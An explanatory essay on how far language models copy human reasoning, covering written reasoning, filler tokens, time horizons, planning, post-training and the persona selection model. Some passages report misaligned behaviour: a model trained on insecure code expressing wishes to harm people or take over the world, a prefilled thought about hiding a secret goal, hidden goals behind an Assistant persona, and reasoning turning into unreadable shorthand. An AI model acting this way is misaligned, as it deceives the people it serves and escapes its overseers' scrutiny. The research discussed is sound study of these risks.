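Christiano suggested a way to tell how much of a model's ability comes from copying people's reasoning. The test compares two ways of forecasting the outcome of a news story from its beginning. In one, the model predicts the outcome directly. In the other, it predicts what a person would write while thinking step by step about the outcome, and the person's conclusion is used as the forecast. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from having learned steps that people take. Those steps would lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reason they work for people.

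Christiano expected a mixed result. A model has read so many news stories that its immediate forecast draws on knowledge people lack, but reasoning should help in other ways. A nearly perfect predictor would gain only a little extra computation from copying a person's steps. He thought AI would transform the world well before models got that good, so he treated the question as empirical.

Written reasoning helps current models. In *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026), models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave substantially better answers with it than without it in competition mathematics, science and programming.

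Writing also gives a model more computation, so copying people isn't the only possible reason. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* describes an experiment that made Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems immediately. It got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt included meaningless filler, such as a string of numbers. Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect. Models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler.

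Filler adds computation but doesn't allow longer chains of calculations. A transformer processes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and later tokens can read the results stored at earlier ones. With 100 layers, no chain of calculations from the question to the answer can be more than 100 layers long, however much filler comes between them. But when the model writes a token itself, the result of the whole stack becomes input to the first layer, so 500 tokens of reasoning allow a chain of up to 50,000 layers.

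| What the model writes before its answer | What an improvement over answering at once could come from |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but the prompt contains filler | Extra calculations side by side |
| A person's reasoning, predicted by a base model | Extra calculations, longer chains of them, and useful steps learned from people |
| Its own reasoning, after training that rewards right answers | All of these, and steps that the model learned from the rewards |

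Today's assistants mostly belong in the last row, so a good result for them isn't clear evidence of copying. *Capable yet Parsimonious* also found that GPT-6 Astra works out elementary steps internally and writes down only the crucial ones, which few textbooks do. Written steps can justify an answer the model already had, so the researchers first compared the collected steps with the native reasoning of open models. A commenter on LessWrong made a similar point about long division. Writing out the steps probably helps a model divide, but sometimes the model may already have the answer and write them out because people do.

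The training text also limits which of a writer's steps a base model could copy. *Process vs. Product*, published by Am I Stronger Yet? in the time of GPT-4, argues that training on books shows a model finished work and not the writing and editing that led to it. Some texts do include the steps, such as worked solutions and forum arguments. But a news report rarely includes the reporter's discarded guesses, so a model can learn to reason about the news only from people who published their reasoning.

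### How much a model can do without writing

*Think Fast* (2026) measures models' time horizons without written reasoning. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person typically takes, that the model completes half the time. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of problems. Some required a single token, some a longer answer, and some a series of actions. The horizon without written reasoning doubled about every 373 days. If that continued, a five-minute horizon would grow to 40 minutes in about three years.

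The trend is less certain than a single figure makes it look. The researchers fitted it only to the models that had the longest horizon when they came out, and they left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose horizons were too short to measure. An earlier measurement, Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon*, used Claude Opus 4.5's estimates of human times instead of recorded times. (CoT is short for "chain of thought", meaning written reasoning.) The ability is also uneven. A commenter on LessWrong reports that, when GPT-5.5 can't write out its reasoning, it is unreliable at counting down while replacing every multiple of 7 with another word.

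These results show that models rely less and less on written steps, but they don't show whether the hidden calculations resemble a person's. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests that the resemblance might weaken in future models because hidden reasoning, unlike written reasoning, doesn't have to look something like the human text a model first trained on. The time horizons alone don't test this prediction.

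### Thinking ahead

Yudkowsky's rap battle took an hour to write, and a model must predict it without stopping to plan, but the model can begin preparing for a rhyme long before it arrives. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains why training encourages this. When a model predicts the fiftieth token, it reads results it stored at the twentieth. If the prediction is bad, training also adjusts the calculations at the twentieth token that produced those results. A model can therefore learn to give up a little accuracy on the current token to make later ones easier to predict.

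Predicting the next token can also require predicting what comes after it. If a story makes it 70% likely that the next animal is a tiger and 30% likely that it is an orangutan, then an article just before the animal's name should be "a" with 70% probability and "an" with 30%. A LessWrong commenter described a test of this kind in which GPT-3 changed its probabilities for the article according to which animal was coming.

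In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans ahead when it writes rhyming couplets. Before the model began the second line, its internal state already represented possible rhyming words, including "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in another rhyme. Human poets often choose the rhyme first too, so at this level the model follows a writer's steps. The line-break study suggests that the underlying calculations can still be quite unlike a writer's.

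### Flawed code

If a predictor copies only the mistakes a writer would make, its mistakes should depend on who seems to be writing. Programming is a good place to check this because anyone can run a program to see whether it works.

Suppose half of all programmers are careful and leave a bug in 5% of their functions, while the other half are careless and leave one in 40%. If one function in a file has a bug, its writer is probably careless, and the chance of a bug in the next function rises from 22.5% to 36%. A good predictor continuing the file would therefore keep writing some buggy functions, even though a good programmer who took over would write clean code.

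OpenAI's researchers saw this pattern in 2021 in Codex, an early model trained on public code. Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also asked for correct code, and the drop in quality was greater for larger models. If the bugs merely confused the model, larger models should have coped better. The widening gap fits Yudkowsky's actress, who plays a character's errors more accurately as she improves. It isn't proof, because larger models might also be better at copying patterns from the prompt without estimating anything about the author.

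Marks and colleagues make the same point about base models in general. A base model trained on a lot of good and bad code can write good code, but it often doesn't, because good code isn't always the most probable continuation. Other mistakes come from gaps in the model's own knowledge, which Marks and colleagues think is why assistants miscount the letter R in "strawberry".

Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this by the kind of character who would give such replies. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless, so training on these replies makes the model treat its own character as more likely to be malicious.

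A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it, as a computer security teacher might. Models trained on this version didn't become broadly malicious. The new requests changed the evidence the code gave about its author. Training here resembles the predictor's belief update in the two-state alarm, although nobody has shown that gradient descent performs that update exactly.

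### When a model reads its own words

A model trains on other people's text, but when it generates text, its input includes its own earlier output, along with any mistakes. One LessWrong commenter, crediting Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued that a model could be far better than people at predicting the next token and still be unable to write a long text, because each token it samples takes it slightly further from the kind of text it trained on.

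The commenter's example was chess commentary. At some point the model writes that a queen has been captured when it hasn't. Chess books don't make this kind of mistake, so the model is now in unfamiliar territory, and it goes on as if the capture had happened. In its simplest form, the argument is a multiplication. If each token has a chance $\epsilon$ of taking the text off track, and nothing ever brings it back, then a text of $n$ tokens stays on track with probability

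$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, a 1,000-token text has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a 5,000-token text has only a 0.7% chance.

The conclusion depends on errors being permanent. Suppose instead that a text that has gone off track has a chance $r$ of recovering at each token. In the long run, the share of time off track settles where losses and recoveries balance, at

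$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + r}$$

If $r$ is one in a hundred, this is about 9%, however long the text is. Another commenter gave the example of a person analyzing a game, who may look at the wrong move and even start writing about it before noticing and correcting the mistake.

Early evidence that models recover from their mistakes was poor. The commenter who raised the argument had asked ChatGPT whether its chess moves were legal, and it almost never withdrew an illegal one unless he told it outright. Training on finished text may be partly responsible, since authors usually delete their false starts. *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, a dialogue between dxu and habryka, suggests another reason: people have learned from experience to avoid the kinds of thinking that lead them to mistakes, while a model that only imitates them will make the same mistake every time.

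Others questioned whether the model's own text is especially unfamiliar to it. The prompts people type are unusual too, and a model samples likely replies, so a long conversation might become more typical as it goes on. Someone proposed testing this by having ChatGPT play several games in a row. If errors compound as LeCun's argument implies, it should play each game worse than the last.

A perfect predictor wouldn't get worse on average as its text got longer. In the example of careful and careless programmers, it writes a buggy first function 22.5% of the time, which raises the probability of a careless author from 50% to 89%. The other 77.5% of the time, the function is clean and the probability falls to 39%. Weighted by how often each occurs, these probabilities still average 50%. Individual programs become more clearly careful or careless as they get longer, in the same proportions as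 human ones. Compounding therefore comes from errors in the model's probabilities, not from sampling itself. Poor text from another source can still lower a model's standard, as when Karvonen's chess network played much worse after 20 random moves.

Long tasks also bring in information from outside. A coding assistant runs its program and reads the error message, which it didn't write and can't easily mistake for success. One commenter concluded that a model may need the outside world to keep it on track, though not necessarily a person. The simple multiplication doesn't describe systems like this, though it may describe a model writing alone.

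### What post-training changes

A base model can serve as a rough assistant without further training. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by putting 14 examples of helpful conversations before the user's question. The model still predicts text, but a helpful reply is now the most likely continuation. Post-training adjusts the model so that it replies this way without the examples. Developers reward replies that human raters prefer, and increasingly they also reward solutions that a program verifies as correct.

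Rewards don't teach the same thing as log loss. A model with the lowest possible log loss gives each reply the frequency that people give it. A model with the highest possible reward always gives the best-scoring reply, however rarely a person would write it. In practice, developers often add a penalty for moving far from the base model. If $p_i$ is the base model's probability for a reply, $R_i$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then the best possible model gives the reply a probability

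$$q_i \propto p_i\, e^{R_i/\beta}$$

Suppose a base model writes sound code 30% of the time, and sound code earns a reward of 1 and flawed code 0. With the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0.25, the probability of sound code rises to 96%. Sound programs keep their frequencies relative to one another, so the result is close to a prediction of what someone who writes sound code would write. With a weaker penalty the probability gets closer to 100%, and with no penalty the human frequencies stop mattering.

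Post-training can leave a model predicting a narrower group of writers, or no longer predicting writers at all. Marks and colleagues describe a common view among developers that post-training mostly draws out abilities the base model already had. They cite conflicting evidence. One study found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in their original training data, while another found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain abilities from scratch.

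Much of the predictor survives after a base model is trained into an assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation formatting, it continued with settings data for a programming notebook, as though the request had been a line in a file. Researchers have also found that most of a base model's internal features carry over to the assistant, and in one study fewer than 1% of the features were new.

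The researchers wrote a message in which a user offers the model a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, and stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the base model gave about 50% to each. Claude's preference for the harmless outcome appeared across 50 versions of the message, including those that swapped heads and tails. If the coin is fair, predicting 88% and 1% gives an average loss of 3.4 bits, against 1 bit for even odds, so the assistant is a worse predictor here than the base model.

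This experiment supports the reviewer who wrote that the question about a model trained only to predict human text was "academic in 2024". No company sells such a model as an assistant, and evidence about pure predictors may not apply to the systems people use. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, in The New Atlantis, goes further and argues that reinforcement learning, which trains models with rewards, is proving the description "glorified autocomplete" wrong. One LessWrong commenter suggested that "tries to give a correct answer" now describes an assistant better than "tries to predict", but expected assistants to fall back on their original training in unfamiliar situations; the cat poem is a small example of this fallback.

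### The assistant as a character

Alexander once assumed that post-training had turned ChatGPT from a simulator into something that answers questions. He came to think it was still a simulator, which training had only restricted to a single character, a helpful and honest assistant. In his view, a model trained to say it is Darth Vader would say so as readily as ChatGPT says it is a language model.

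Marks and colleagues at Anthropic developed this idea into the persona selection model. A base model learns to write many characters, including real people, fictional ones and robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. Users who talk to Claude are mostly talking to this character, and its traits largely explain what Claude does.

Some odd behaviour fits this account well. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Nobody would train an assistant to claim this, but a human shopkeeper might say it. When researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model completed the thought with "making paperclips", a stock example in stories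 about dangerous AI.

Lu and colleagues also found evidence inside the models, a direction in the internal state that separates the Assistant from other characters. Pushing a model away from the Assistant along this direction made it seem to forget that it was an AI. The same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful professionals. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find it easier to interpret features that come from human text, in which case the evidence would favour their own account more than it should.

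Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter public statement, describes human-like behaviour as the default and says the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yudkowsky, who thought human-like thinking would be a surprise. His actress also behaves like the person she plays, and a good predictor of people should produce a human-like character whether or not the calculations behind it are human-like.

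Marks and colleagues are least sure about what lies behind the character. At one extreme, the model could be like a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. At the other, it could be like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. In between, it might have a simple mechanism for choosing characters. For example, a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might switch characters until one kept them engaged, even if none of the characters had that aim. Yudkowsky's post is compatible with all of these views, since an actress who knows more than her character may or may not have plans of her own.

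The coin flip could fit any of these accounts. A shoggoth might share the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits might leak into text that another character is supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would leave more room for goals that belong to no character. However, when companies scaled up post-training substantially in 2025, the researchers saw no sign that their account was becoming less useful. Programs that learned chess and Go from rewards alone show that goal-directed behaviour can arise without a human character to copy.

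The researchers also don't know whether a model treats its written reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts or only as a place to calculate. If it treats the reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts, the reasoning should stay readable, because a human-like character thinks in words. Otherwise, rewards could turn it into a private shorthand. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's brief notes with a person's working would not show which is true, because an expert's notes can be just as brief.
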